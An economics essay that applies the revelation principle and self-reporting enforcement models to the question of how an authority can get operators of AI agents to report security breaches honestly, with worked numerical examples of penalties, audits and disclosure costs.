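# Can mechanism design make operators of AI agents report security incidents honestly? The revelation principle and its limits

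## What a reporting mechanism is and what the revelation principle says

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules when the participants know things the rule-maker does not and act in their own interests. Economists have used it to design auctions, regulate monopolies and work out how a group can pay for something all its members use. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email, databases and code. Their security incidents present the same kind of problem, because the company that runs an agent tends to learn of a breach before anyone else and often loses money by reporting it.

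An operator is the company or person that runs an AI agent and would have to report its incidents. Suppose two operators, A and B, have agents that call the same tools and read and write some of the same data. An attacker gets control of A's agent, and whatever that agent then writes into the shared data can mislead B's agent. A finds the intrusion in its logs. B has no access to those logs, so it notices nothing until its own agent misbehaves, and perhaps not even then. If A warned B promptly, B could cut the connection, but A's customers and potential litigants could also learn that A had let an attacker in.

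*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains how private information of this sort arises in multi-agent systems. Each agent has a limited context, so the others don't know what it has read unless it passes the material on. An agent's behaviour is also hard to infer from its model's parameters, and agents show their reasoning selectively or not at all. The paper considers a supervising agent and its sub-agents. The information gap is probably wider between two companies, because A also has commercial reasons not to let B see its records.

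An authority, such as a regulator or an industry exchange, wants A to report any breach, attempted attack or near miss. It needs rules that lead A to file these reports and to file them truthfully. The revelation principle, a theorem from the 1970s, solves less of this problem than it first appears to. In its usual summary, any outcome that some set of rules can achieve can also be achieved by a set of rules under which everyone tells the truth.

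### Mechanisms, types and incentives

Leonid Hurwicz, who began mechanism design in 1960, defined a mechanism as a system of communication. Participants send messages, and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize. In incident reporting, the messages are whatever operators may file, and the outcomes are the fines, audits, warnings and publicity that follow. Silence also counts as a message, because the authority can attach consequences to it.

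A participant's type is its private information relevant to the outcome. For A, this is mainly whether it has suffered a breach and how bad the breach was. A direct mechanism asks each participant for its type. The definition does not require truthful answers, and Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, warned that the label "preference revelation mechanisms" could mislead because participants may misreport even when everyone has settled into a stable pattern of play.

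An equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each participant, from which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. A direct mechanism is incentive-compatible when truthful reporting is an equilibrium, so that each participant does best by telling the truth if the others do. Hurwicz's 1972 definition was stricter, requiring truth-telling to be a dominant strategy, which means it is each participant's best choice whatever the others do.

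A mechanism also faces a participation constraint, which requires that nobody do worse by joining than by staying out. A regulator with legal powers can partly ignore this constraint, but a voluntary industry exchange cannot, and theory suggests that an exchange will struggle to meet it. Warnings about breaches resemble a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it. The Academy's paper cites Mailath and Postlewaite's result that when a public project needs everyone's voluntary agreement, the probability of funding it tends to zero as the number of participants grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though all the participants know that they would jointly gain from the project.

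### The theorem and its proof

Direct mechanisms are a small subset of all mechanisms, but by the revelation principle, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the outcome of a truthful equilibrium of some direct mechanism.

The first version of the revelation principle came from a result about voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no significant voting system without an element of chance can prevent voters from gaining by misrepresenting their preferences. The proof concerned dominant strategies, which are best for a participant whatever the others do. Myerson (1977) and Dasgupta and colleagues extended the principle to participants who know only the probabilities of one another's types. Myerson's paper, *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem*, was a working paper that became a journal article in 1979. Several other economists, including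 Holmström and Rosenthal, reached the same result independently.

The proof is short. It starts with any mechanism, however elaborate, which might include severity grades, hearings, deadlines and a hotline. The mechanism's outcome rule is g, A's type is a, and B's type is b. In equilibrium, A follows a strategy σ, which picks a message σ(a) for each type a that A might have, and B follows a strategy τ, so the outcome is g(σ(a), τ(b)). The strategies may involve lying, delaying or saying nothing.

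Now bring in a mediator who asks A and B, separately and in confidence, for their types. The mediator works out the message each would have sent under the old rules, feeds those messages into g and carries out the result. This is a direct mechanism, and its outcome rule, h, is

h(a, b) = g(σ(a), τ(b)).

Suppose B answers truthfully. If A does so as well, A gets exactly what it got before. If A instead claims to be of some other type a′, the mediator sends the message σ(a′) on its behalf. But A could have sent σ(a′) itself under the old rules, and in equilibrium it had nothing to gain by doing so. Write u(x, a) for the value of outcome x to an operator of type a, and E for the average over what A believes about B. Because σ was A's best strategy,

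E[u(g(σ(a), τ(b)), a)] ≥ E[u(g(σ(a′), τ(b)), a)].

The left side is what A gets from the mediator by telling the truth, and the right side is what A gets by lying. Telling the truth is therefore a best reply for A when B tells the truth. The same reasoning applies to B and to any number of further participants, which completes the proof. In the dominant-strategy version, the inequality holds for every message B might send, so no averaging is needed. Gibbard's proof uses the same substitution, and Vlek writes it out for n voters in the lecture slides *Allan Gibbard*.

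Myerson (2007) explained in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, that in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself". Participants lose nothing by being honest with the mediator, because it tells on their behalf any lies they would have told in that equilibrium.

### What happens to an outcome in which operators conceal

The following example applies this to A and B, with all sums in millions of dollars. In a given period, A suffers a breach with probability 0.2. If the breach becomes known, A bears a disclosure cost d = 2 from lost customers, damaged reputation and lawsuits, apart from any fine. An audit or an outsider finds an unreported breach with detection probability p, which is either 0.25 or 0.1. A then pays a concealment penalty s, which the authority can set at up to 12. An operator that reports a breach may have to pay a reporting charge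 r, which is zero for now.

At the lower detection probability of 0.1, staying silent after a breach gives A an expected loss of 0.1 × (12 + 2) = 1.4, counting both the penalty and the disclosure cost. Reporting costs A 2 for certain, so A stays silent (the general condition is covered with the case for fines and audits). In equilibrium, the authority receives no report whether or not A has had a breach. With probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, a breach occurs and neither the authority nor B ever learns of it.

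The revelation principle implies that this outcome has a truthful equivalent, and its proof shows how to construct one. The mediator asks A whether it has had a breach. A says yes. The mediator then finds that A would have filed nothing under the old rules and proceeds as though A had filed nothing.

| After a breach at A, with p = 0.1 | Original rules | Truthful equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A's message | None | "Yes, we had a breach", in confidence |
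| Warning to B | None | None |
| Chance that an audit or outsider finds the breach | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A's expected loss | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The mediator now knows everything but may not act on it, either by warning B or by sending the auditors to A any sooner than they would have gone anyway. A's honesty depends on this restraint. If the mediator warned B one time in ten and the warning made the breach public, with everything else unchanged, A's expected loss from an honest answer would rise to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.46. The expected loss from a denial would still be 1.4, so A would go back to denying.

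Even in the version that works, A gains nothing by being truthful, because it loses 1.4 after a breach whichever answer it gives. Incentive compatibility requires only that lying bring no gain, so a tie is enough. An authority could run this mechanism and truthfully announce that every operator reports every breach, yet leave B as exposed as before.

### Equivalence between mechanisms and useful disclosure

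If some mechanism produces an outcome, the theorem guarantees that a mechanism with honest reporting can produce the same outcome. It does not establish that any mechanism gets the warning to B. That depends on d, p, s and whatever else the authority has to work with. Hammond (1993), one of the principle's discoverers, complained in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies* that readers often take the principle for a sufficient condition when it supplies only a necessary one.

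The revelation principle is very useful as a necessary condition, mostly for ruling out outcomes. An authority cannot examine every reporting scheme, but it can often examine every direct one, because the incentive constraints are a list of inequalities. If no direct mechanism with honest answers gets B warned, no other mechanism will either, so the authority can stop redesigning the form.

Myerson's lecture contains a small example of this use. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20, each with even odds. Each knows only their own value. A mediator asks for both values and sets the price halfway between them. This rule is not incentive-compatible, because a seller who values the object at $0 earns more by claiming $80. An honest answer brings a price of $10 or $50 with equal chances, for an average profit of $30. Claiming $80 loses the sale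 to the low-value buyer but brings $90 from the high-value one, for an average profit of $45.

Myerson then solves for the best plan that treats the two sides alike, gives neither a reason to lie and leaves neither worse off for taking part. When exactly one side is eager to trade (a seller at 0 or a buyer at 100), the plan lets the sale go ahead only five times in six, at a price that just lets the reluctant side break even. Overall, to keep both sides honest, the plan leaves two people who would both gain from trading without a deal one time in twelve. By the revelation principle, no haggling procedure that treats them alike can do better.

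The example also depends on the two traders speaking to the mediator separately. If the eager seller knew that the buyer had already admitted to valuing the object at 100, the seller could expect a profit of about 67 by claiming 80 but only 50 by being honest, and so would lie. Reporting schemes have the same weakness, since what A will admit may depend on what it has already heard about B.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. They treat a model provider's type as the pattern of test results its system would generate, and use the revelation principle to consider only direct mechanisms. They then ask which requirements a regulator could enforce through incentives alone, deterring every provider that fails the requirement and keeping every one that meets it. Their condition is that the set of failing patterns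 must be closed and convex. Convexity means that a random mixture of two failing models must also count as failing; otherwise a provider could pass by switching between two bad models. As a result, a regulator may be able to enforce each item on a checklist separately but not the whole list. Testing whether an aim is attainable before writing the rules is a good example of what the theory can offer a regulator. However, the analysis assumes that one provider's outcome does not depend on what other providers do, which is not true of operators whose agents share data.

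### One truthful equilibrium among several

The revelation principle also does not guarantee that participants will report honestly. Its proof shows that truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the new mechanism, but there may be other equilibria, and participants could settle on one of those instead.

Dasgupta and colleagues recognized this problem and built an example in which switching to a direct mechanism can lead to a worse outcome. Their original game gives each of two players three possible messages, and every dominant-strategy equilibrium leads to an acceptable outcome. The direct version keeps only two messages per player, one for each type. Without the third message, a lie that used to do worse than the truth now does equally well, and if both players tell it, they reach an outcome that is bad by the planner's standard and also wasteful for the players. Dasgupta and colleagues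 thought people might reasonably be expected to tell the truth when they lose nothing by it, and they proved that the problem disappears, for dominant strategies, when no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes.

That reassurance does not hold for A and B if the attack has spread, so that both have suffered a breach and each knows about the other's. The authority charges nothing for a report. If only one of them reports, the report exposes both, and the silent one pays the full penalty. When B reports, A loses 2 by reporting and 2 + 12 = 14 by keeping quiet, so honesty by both is an equilibrium. When B keeps quiet, A loses 2 by reporting but, at p = 0.1, expects to lose only 1.4 by keeping quiet. Each operator therefore strictly prefers silence if the other is silent, which makes silence by both an equilibrium too. Both are better off in it than if both report, and they need not meet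 to arrange it. At p = 0.25, the expected loss from shared silence rises to 3.5 and this equilibrium disappears. The authority's difficulty thus comes from combining weak detection with a rule that relies on each operator fearing that the other will report.

Hammond considered this the main problem with the principle. He noted that the truthful equilibrium is not always the most plausible one, and cited a 1984 paper by Demski and Sappington in which two agents who know about each other move together to an untruthful equilibrium that leaves both better off. The Academy's paper reports infinitely many equilibria in the double auction, where a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade if the prices cross. The results range from the best that incentives allow to no gains from trade.

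Implementation theory is a separate body of work on designing mechanisms in which every equilibrium is acceptable. Eric Maskin showed in 1977 when this is possible for participants who know one another's characteristics. Two technical conditions on the planner's goal are together sufficient if there are at least three participants. The theorem therefore doesn't cover A and B on their own, though this doesn't make the task impossible for them. An authority that wants to rely on honest reports must show both that honesty is an equilibrium under its rules and that there is no dishonest equilibrium operators could comfortably settle into.

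### What the proof takes for granted

The proof requires a mediator that fixes its response to every possible answer in advance and then keeps to it. Myerson calls this mediator trustworthy, and the assumption is known as commitment. In the concealing example, it requires an authority that knows of a breach at A, and knows that B is in danger, to do nothing because it committed to that response.

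The proof also assumes that an operator of any type can freely give any answer. That is accurate for a box on a form but less so for server logs. An operator that has suffered a breach can hand over or withhold the logs that show it, but an operator that hasn't cannot easily produce such logs.

To carry out A's old strategy, the mediator must know that strategy and the payoffs and probabilities behind it. Dasgupta and colleagues noted that when participants act on their expectations, a planner can construct the mechanism only if it knows the probabilities they assign to one another's characteristics. The disclosure cost d raises the same difficulty, since A knows far better than any regulator how many customers it would lose. The authority can treat d as part of A's type and ask A to report it too, but then it needs a reliable estimate of how d varies across operators, and A could lie about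 d as well.

The proof of the revelation principle assumes a single mediator, but an operator with customers in several countries may answer to several regulators and also belong to an industry exchange. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) find that rule-makers competing for the same participants can sustain outcomes that standard mechanisms cannot, by telling different participants different things about how their rules work. When there is more than one authority, a search limited to simple direct mechanisms may therefore miss some achievable outcomes.

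Finally, the version proved above assumes that A's type is settled before the mediator asks about it. A either knows of a breach or does not, and cannot influence which. A real operator decides how much to spend on looking for intrusions, and has a reason to look less hard if it expects to be penalized for what it finds. Myerson's general version of the theorem does allow for hidden actions. In that version, the mediator recommends what each participant should do, and the rules must make it worthwhile to obey as well as to report honestly.

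## The case that fines and audits can make reporting truthful

When detection was weak, A admitted its breach to the mediator only because the mediator promised to do nothing with the admission. An authority that also sets fines can act on A's report, even in ways that hurt A, as long as reporting leaves A no worse off than concealment. Economists who study law enforcement have worked out how lenient the authority must be, and their results are the best reason to think that the revelation principle applies to incident reporting.

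Kaplow and Shavell (1994) developed the central model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* to study which rules an enforcement authority should choose. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, had already studied how a polluting firm behaves when the authority cannot perfectly enforce its pollution limits or reporting rules.

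### A small charge for reporting and a large penalty for concealment

Each person in the model decides whether to commit an act that does harm h to others. The act brings the person a benefit b, which varies from one person to the next. An authority audits people at random with probability p. Each audit costs c and always uncovers the truth, and anyone it catches pays s. Someone who owns up beforehand pays r instead and escapes the audit. A person who has done harm therefore expects to lose ps by keeping quiet and loses r for certain by reporting. Reporting is at least as good whenever

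r ≤ ps.

If we ignore the disclosure cost for now, then with s = 12 and p = 0.25, A would report a breach as long as the charge was at most 3. At p = 0.1, the limit falls to 1.2.

Operators don't choose to have breaches, but a small change to the model allows for that. Kaplow and Shavell consider a firm whose conduct only sometimes causes harm and which reports the harm when it happens. The reporting rule is the same. Suppose skipping a precaution saves an operator money but creates a 0.2 chance of a breach. The operator expects to pay 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for skipping it, so it skips the precaution if the saving is at least 0.6.

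### Why self-reporting costs less to enforce

Kaplow and Shavell prove that self-reporting can lower the cost of any enforcement scheme without changing how people behave. They start with a scheme without reporting, in which the authority audits each person with probability p, at a cost of c per audit, and imposes a penalty s on those it catches doing harm. They then keep p and s the same but let anyone who reports a harmful act pay r = ps instead. People who do harm expect to lose the same amount as before, so the same people commit the act, but the authority no longer has to audit those who report. If F(ps) is the share of people who refrain because their benefit from the act is below ps, the cost of audits falls from pc per person to pcF(ps).

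The table below applies this to 1,000 operators like A, 200 of which have had a breach. It assumes that only audits can detect a breach. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| p = 0.25, s = 12, r = 3 | Without self-reporting | With self-reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 250 | 200 |
| Breaches the authority learns of | 50 | 200 |
| Total fines and charges | 600 | 600 |
| Expected payment per breach | 3 | 3 |

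In the model, the only gain is the 50 audits saved. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early notice of a toxic spill may help limit the damage. For operators whose agents share data, early notice is most of the benefit, because the authority can now warn B about every breach at A rather than a quarter of them.

The penalty s should be as large as possible, because a larger penalty lets the authority audit less often with the same effect, an argument that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. The charge should equal ps exactly, because nobody would report if it were higher, and the authority could audit less often without losing any reports if it were lower.

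Self-reporting also makes at least some enforcement always worthwhile. Without it, the authority has to spread its first audits over the whole population, and if audits are expensive enough, it does better to do none. With self-reporting, it audits only people who report no harm. When p and r are close to zero, almost everyone commits the act and reports it, so there is almost nobody to audit and the first bit of deterrence costs almost nothing. Further deterrence does cost money, so the best charge in this model is somewhat less than the harm done.

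### Incidents of different severity

Incidents range from near misses to serious breaches, and an operator could report a serious breach as a minor one. Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to n harmful acts of increasing severity. A person reports one of the acts, or reports having done nothing, and the authority sets a charge and an audit probability for each possible report. An audit reveals what the person did and may lead to a further penalty. The charge and penalty together cannot exceed a fixed maximum, which might be everything the person owns.

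This part of the analysis needs the revelation principle because people would routinely lie under many of the possible schemes. The appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Kaplow and Shavell (1991), argues that the search can leave out all of those schemes, using the same substitution as the principle's proof. If people who commit act 2 do best by reporting act 1, the authority can treat a report of act 2 as it previously treated a report of act 1. Those people then have no reason to lie, and their behaviour stays the same.

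Unlike in the general proof, the authority doesn't ask for a person's full type, because that would include the benefit b, and checking the answer would probably cost too much. The argument still works because a person's expected payment depends only on the act and the report, so b doesn't affect which report is cheapest.

With only truthful schemes left to compare, Kaplow and Shavell find the best one. People who report truthfully pay the charge and nothing more, even if the authority audits them. People who lie and get caught pay the maximum. Those who report no harm pay no charge but face the most frequent audits. If R is the highest charge on the list and S is the maximum total payment, the audit probability for a report with charge r is

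(R − r)/(S − r).

As an illustration, take a maximum of 12, a charge of 1 for a minor breach and a charge of 3 for a serious one. An operator that has had a serious breach then faces these choices:

| Report | Charge | Chance of an audit | Further penalty if audited | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breach | 0 | 0.25 | 12 | 3 |
| Minor breach | 1 | 0.18 | 11 | 3 |
| Serious breach | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

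An operator gains nothing by overstating or understating a breach. One with a minor breach pays 1 if it tells the truth and expects to pay 3 if it claims anything else, so it strictly prefers honesty. The authority never audits operators that report the worst category, because they have nothing worse to hide, though it might still want to inspect them to check that they have fixed the vulnerability.

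The authority can break the tie in the last column by setting the charge slightly below the expected penalty. Kaplow and Shavell note this option, but assume instead that people tell the truth when they are indifferent. Either way, the result improves on the truthful equivalent of concealment, in which A was also indifferent but B never got a warning.

### Risk aversion, mistaken audits and paperwork

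The analysis so far applies to an operator that cares only about its average loss. Many people would pay extra to avoid a gamble, and a small operator would probably do the same if a fine of 12 could ruin it. The 1991 paper works through this case in detail. The highest charge a risk-averse person will accept is the one that feels as bad as the gamble, and it is more than the gamble's average loss, ps.

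Suppose an operator has wealth of 16 and values wealth by its square root. If it conceals an incident, it has a 0.75 chance of keeping 16 and a 0.25 chance of being left with 4, for an average value of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. Having 12.25 for certain is worth the same, so the operator would pay a charge of up to 3.75 for reporting, while a risk-neutral operator would pay up to 3. Self-reporting therefore has a second advantage, which is that operators who did harm pay a known amount and bear no risk. Without self-reporting, the best fine may be below the maximum, because a very large fine puts a heavy risk on everyone who commits the act. That reason for a lower fine disappears when everyone who did harm reports it, because nobody then has to pay the large fine.

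That last point depends on accurate audits. Kaplow and Shavell also consider audits that miss a real offence with probability q₀ and wrongly find one with probability q₁. The highest charge at which an offender will still report then falls to p(1 − q₀)s. If audits miss one breach in five, A will report only if the charge is at most 0.25 × 0.8 × 12 = 2.4.

Errors make any enforcement scheme less effective, but they increase the advantage of schemes with self-reporting. The authority has to audit more often to keep up the same deterrence, so it avoids more audits by exempting operators who report. Errors also penalize innocent operators, which is harder to accept. If audits wrongly find a breach at one clean operator in twenty, the 200 audits in the earlier example will produce about ten penalties of 12, all on innocent operators, since every guilty one has already reported. Kaplow and Shavell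 acknowledge this and suggest that lower penalties may be appropriate when people are risk-averse. AI agents' logs can be long and hard to interpret, so false findings would be a good reason for an authority auditing them not to set the penalty at its maximum.

Reports also take work to process. Let k be the administrative cost of collecting a payment. Each report saves an expected audit cost of pc but adds (1 − p)k, because the authority now collects from people it would not otherwise have caught. At p = 0.25, self-reporting saves money only if an audit costs more than three times as much as processing a report. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that it may not be worth asking for reports of the least harmful acts. That conclusion is too pessimistic for near misses, because the calculation leaves out the value of what other operators could learn from them.

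### Adding the disclosure cost

Neither version of the paper includes the disclosure cost, which matters greatly for AI agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that incident reports could damage a company's reputation by associating it with unsafe agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes companies suppressing forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this in cyber insurance and says there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

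The disclosure cost d is easy to add to the model, although the calculation that follows is an extension and not a result of Kaplow and Shavell. An operator that reports pays r and bears d for certain. An operator that conceals pays s and bears d only if the breach comes to light, which happens with probability p. It therefore reports if

r + d ≤ p(s + d),

or equivalently if r ≤ ps − (1 − p)d. The highest workable charge falls by (1 − p)d rather than by the whole of d, because concealment doesn't always succeed in keeping the breach secret.

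With d = 2, s = 12 and p = 0.25, the right side of the first inequality is 3.5, so the charge can be up to 1.5, half the maximum without the disclosure cost. A then reports every breach, and the authority can warn B without giving A a reason to conceal breaches again, because the calculation already includes A's loss from exposure. At p = 0.1, where A stayed silent even though reporting was free, the authority would have to pay A 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 for a report.

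Reporting can involve no payment in either direction only if p is at least d/(s + d), which here is 1/7, or about 0.14. An authority stuck at p = 0.1 would instead have to raise the penalty to 18, above the limit of 12. Threatening executives with prison would also add to the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell show that a threat of imprisonment strengthens a self-reporting scheme at no cost to society if everyone reports and audits make no mistakes, because nobody goes to prison.

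More audits would probably be a better remedy than payments. Suppose again that there are 1,000 operators, 200 of them with breaches, and that all detection comes from audits. Paying 0.6 for each report would cost the authority 120. Raising p from 0.1 to 1/7 would require about 34 more audits of the operators that report no breach. This would be cheaper than the payments if each audit cost less than 3.5. The extra audits would also raise an operator's expected loss from a breach from 1.4 to 2, giving it more reason to prevent one. With payments, an operator whose customers barely cared about breaches could invent one to collect the money.

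Kaplow and Shavell exclude such rewards from their model because authorities do not offer them in practice, but they note that their results would still hold with rewards up to some limit. They say that Mookherjee and Png's 1989 paper on auditing sets no limit on rewards and relies on risk aversion to keep them from growing too large.

The condition also rules out the equilibrium in which A and B both stay silent. If p is high enough for A to report when B is silent, A will also report when B does, because B's report can only raise the chance that A's breach is discovered. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for A.

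The required detection probability rises with an operator's loss from disclosure, from 1/3 at d = 6 to 1/2 at d = 12. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) contains a similar result in a different setting, where audits must detect lies more often as the private gain from lying grows. Certification in that setting has a fixed cost, and it is cheaper than auditing if that cost is low enough. For operators with a great deal to lose from disclosure, routine outside inspection of everyone may therefore be more cost-effective than very frequent audits of those who report nothing.

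### Related results on auditing and evasion

Kaplow and Shavell note that Malik's 1993 article on regulating randomly varying pollution was written independently of their own working paper. According to *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with Self-Reporting Requirement*, Malik also found that self-reporting reduces the monitoring needed, because the authority can target its audits.

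Two papers by Robert Innes change the assumptions about detection. The first, *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* (2000), lets some violators be easier to catch than others and finds that the best scheme does not get all of them to report. If half of all operators faced p = 0.25 and the other half p = 0.1, a charge of 1.5 would bring in reports only from the first half. Innes argues that such a scheme can still be worthwhile, because a penalty large enough to deter violators who are hard to catch is excessive for those who are easy to catch, and self-reporting gives the easily caught a lower one. This is less reassuring for incident reporting, because the missing reports would come from the operators whose breaches outsiders are least likely to discover.

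In *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, Innes (2001) considers violators who spend money to avoid getting caught. Those who report don't need to do this, so society saves the expense, and the authority can sometimes achieve the same deterrence with less enforcement. Likewise, an operator that planned to report a breach would have no reason to spend money deleting or disguising its logs.

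Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024), in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, combine evasion and timing in a model that fits security incidents fairly well. A problem arises at a random time, only the agent (here a company, not a program) sees it, and it does damage until someone fixes it. The principal, in the authority's role, can audit at any time. The agent can report the problem, fix it quietly or pay to make audits less effective. One example is Volkswagen, which developed software to defeat emissions tests after executives found that a new engine would not comply with US law.

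The usual revelation principle does not automatically apply when checking a report costs money or when events unfold over several periods, a point Wang and colleagues credit to Robert Townsend in 1988. They therefore prove a new version for this setting. They start with any policy the principal might adopt, including one under which the agent delays or hides the problem, and construct another under which the agent reports immediately. The agent's expected cost stays the same, and the principal is no worse off. The new policy sets the maximum penalty for concealment, which the agent never pays because it reports immediately.

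However, if the agent can defeat audits completely at some cost, the principal cannot charge it more than that cost for reporting. Suppose A could make its breach impossible to find by spending 1. A would then report only if reporting cost it no more than 1 in total. Since disclosure alone costs 2, the authority would have to pay A at least 1, however large the penalty. Spending money to make logs harder to alter could therefore encourage honest reporting more than raising the fine would.

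The best policy under perfect evasion runs in cycles. The principal covers part of the cost of fixing a reported problem, and the agent's share rises over time until it equals the cost of evasion. The principal then audits after a random delay. If the audit finds nothing, the agent's share returns to its lowest level and the cycle starts again. Wang and colleagues find that the best policy has the same structure when a third party, such as a non-profit organization, may discover the problem independently. Customers or security researchers may similarly discover an operator's breach before an auditor does.

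Limited audit budgets can leave some reports dishonest. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) analyses US audits of company profits. If a firm caught understating its profit has to pay π times the tax it tried to avoid, an audit probability of 1/π is just enough to make lying pointless. A lower probability fails to deter lying and a higher one wastes money, so the tax authority either audits a report at that rate or leaves it alone. Under some conditions, the best policy is to make one entire class of firms subject to audits and exempt another, even though the exempt firms will lie. An authority short of auditors might similarly get full reporting from large operators and almost none from small ones, even though an attacker could use a small operator's agent to reach a large one's data.

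### What the model assumes about the enforcer

The authority in these models needs little information to get people to report. In the basic version, the limit on the charge is ps, and the authority chooses both p and s. It needs to know the harm and the spread of benefits only to choose the best level of deterrence. The disclosure cost d removes much of this advantage, because it varies between operators and the authority can't observe it.

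Operators must also know that they have had a breach and accurately estimate their chance of getting caught. Kaplow and Shavell list ignorance, underestimated risks and too small a discount from authorities among the reasons people fail to report. They also note that penalty reductions are often modest even when the chance of punishment is well below one. By their formula, the discount should be s(1 − p) for a penalty s and a chance of punishment p, so a penalty of 12 with p = 0.25 should be reduced by 9. The discount should also shrink as evidence accumulates, so an operator that reports before anyone suspects it should get much more leniency than one that reports when investigators are already close to catching it.

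Someone also has to control all the consequences of a report. A regulator can promise a charge of 1.5, but if a court or another regulator can use the report to impose a further penalty of 2, A faces a total of 3.5 and will stay silent at p = 0.25.

Above all, the authority has to keep to the rules it announced. After A reports a serious breach, its admission might support the full penalty of 12, but the authority must collect only the charge. The authority must also keep auditing operators that report no breach, even though they are all telling the truth when the scheme works. In the example of 1,000 operators, it would audit 200 of the 800 clean ones every period and, if its audits were accurate, never find a breach.

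## The case that the principle extends to evidence operators can hide but not forge

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, anyone can file any report, and the authority relies on audits to catch liars. An authority could also rule out some lies from the start by asking operators to send server logs with the form, since an operator without a breach cannot easily produce logs of one. Economists call such material hard evidence, meaning proof that its holder can withhold but not fabricate.

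Hard evidence usually helps the authority because it limits the lies operators can tell, but it also invalidates a step in the proof of the revelation principle. Green and Laffont (1986) first noticed this in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* and worked out when the principle still holds.

### The nesting condition

Green and Laffont consider a principal, here the authority, and one participant, here an operator, whose true type limits what it can say. C(t) is the set of types that an operator of type t can pass as. An operator can always report truthfully, so C(t) includes t. In the standard theorem, C(t) contains every type, but with hard evidence it may be much smaller.

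Their nested range condition is that if X can pass as Y and Y can pass as Z, then X can pass as Z. In symbols, whenever t′ is in C(t), everything in C(t′) is also in C(t).

The proof needs the nesting condition because it assumes that, under the old rules, A could have sent any message the mediator now sends for it. With hard evidence, this may be false. Suppose type t′ used to pass itself off as t″, and A can pass as t′ but not as t″. By claiming to be t′, A gets the mediator to send a message that A could not have supported on its own. The old equilibrium doesn't guarantee that A wouldn't want this, because A never had the option. Under the nesting condition, A had the option and turned it down, so the proof holds.

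In *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) state that, for a single participant, the revelation principle holds if and only if the relation "can pass as" is transitive. Transitivity is the same condition under another name.

### A scheme that works only because some operators lie

Suppose the authority recognizes three grades of incident (severe, moderate and none) and wants logs to support each report. An operator can trim its logs enough to make an incident look one grade milder. Trimming them enough to make it look two grades milder would leave gaps that anyone would notice, and nobody can make an incident look worse than it was. The authority wants to charge an operator 5 for a severe incident and nothing otherwise. There are no audits and no disclosure cost in this example.

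It can do this by charging 5 for a report of "severe", 5 for "moderate" and 0 for "none".

| True state | Reports the operator can support | What it reports | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe breach | Severe, moderate | Either | 5 |
| Moderate breach | Moderate, none | None | 0 |
| No breach | None | None | 0 |

The authority gets the outcome it wanted, but only because operators with moderate breaches understate them. A truthful scheme would have to charge those operators 0 for reporting "moderate". Operators with severe breaches can also support that report, so they would make it and pay 0 too. Therefore, no list of charges can make all three kinds of operator report honestly and still collect 5 from the severe cases alone.

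Green and Laffont's counterexample has this structure, with three types and two outcomes. In the general pattern Zhang and colleagues describe, each type can make itself look a bit better than it is, but not much better.

If operators became good enough at trimming to make a severe breach look like no breach at all, the nesting condition would hold again. The authority then couldn't get the outcome it wanted by any means, because operators with severe breaches would report "none" along with everyone else. The condition would also hold if operators could instead no longer pass off a severe breach as moderate. In that case, the authority could reach its outcome with honest reports by charging 5 for "severe" and nothing for the other two. Nesting therefore guarantees that dishonest schemes can't do anything honest ones can't, but it doesn't make honest schemes more powerful.

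Whether real operators' evidence nests depends on how they conceal incidents. If each incident leaves a set of documents and operators conceal by leaving some out, one operator can pass as another whenever it holds all of the other's documents. The evidence then nests, because a subset of a subset is also a subset. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) places its own model in this class, since people in it can hide favourable evidence but not fabricate it. Doctoring a continuous log is more like the three-grade example, because small gaps may escape notice when large ones don't. An authority that insists on complete, tamper-evident logs could therefore strengthen its own position but lose the guarantee that it need only consider honest schemes.

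### Asking for a claim and a matching file

Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, argues that the principle fails here only because Green and Laffont define an outcome too narrowly. In their model, the evidence an operator presents is its report. In Strausz's model, the operator first reports without having to show evidence, and the mechanism then specifies both what the operator pays and which evidence it must show.

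In the three-grade example, an operator that claims a severe breach would have to submit logs showing one and pay 5. An operator that claims a moderate breach or no breach would have to submit logs showing no breach and would pay nothing. Every operator can now report honestly. An operator with a severe breach gains nothing by claiming a moderate one, because it can't produce the logs showing no breach that this claim requires.

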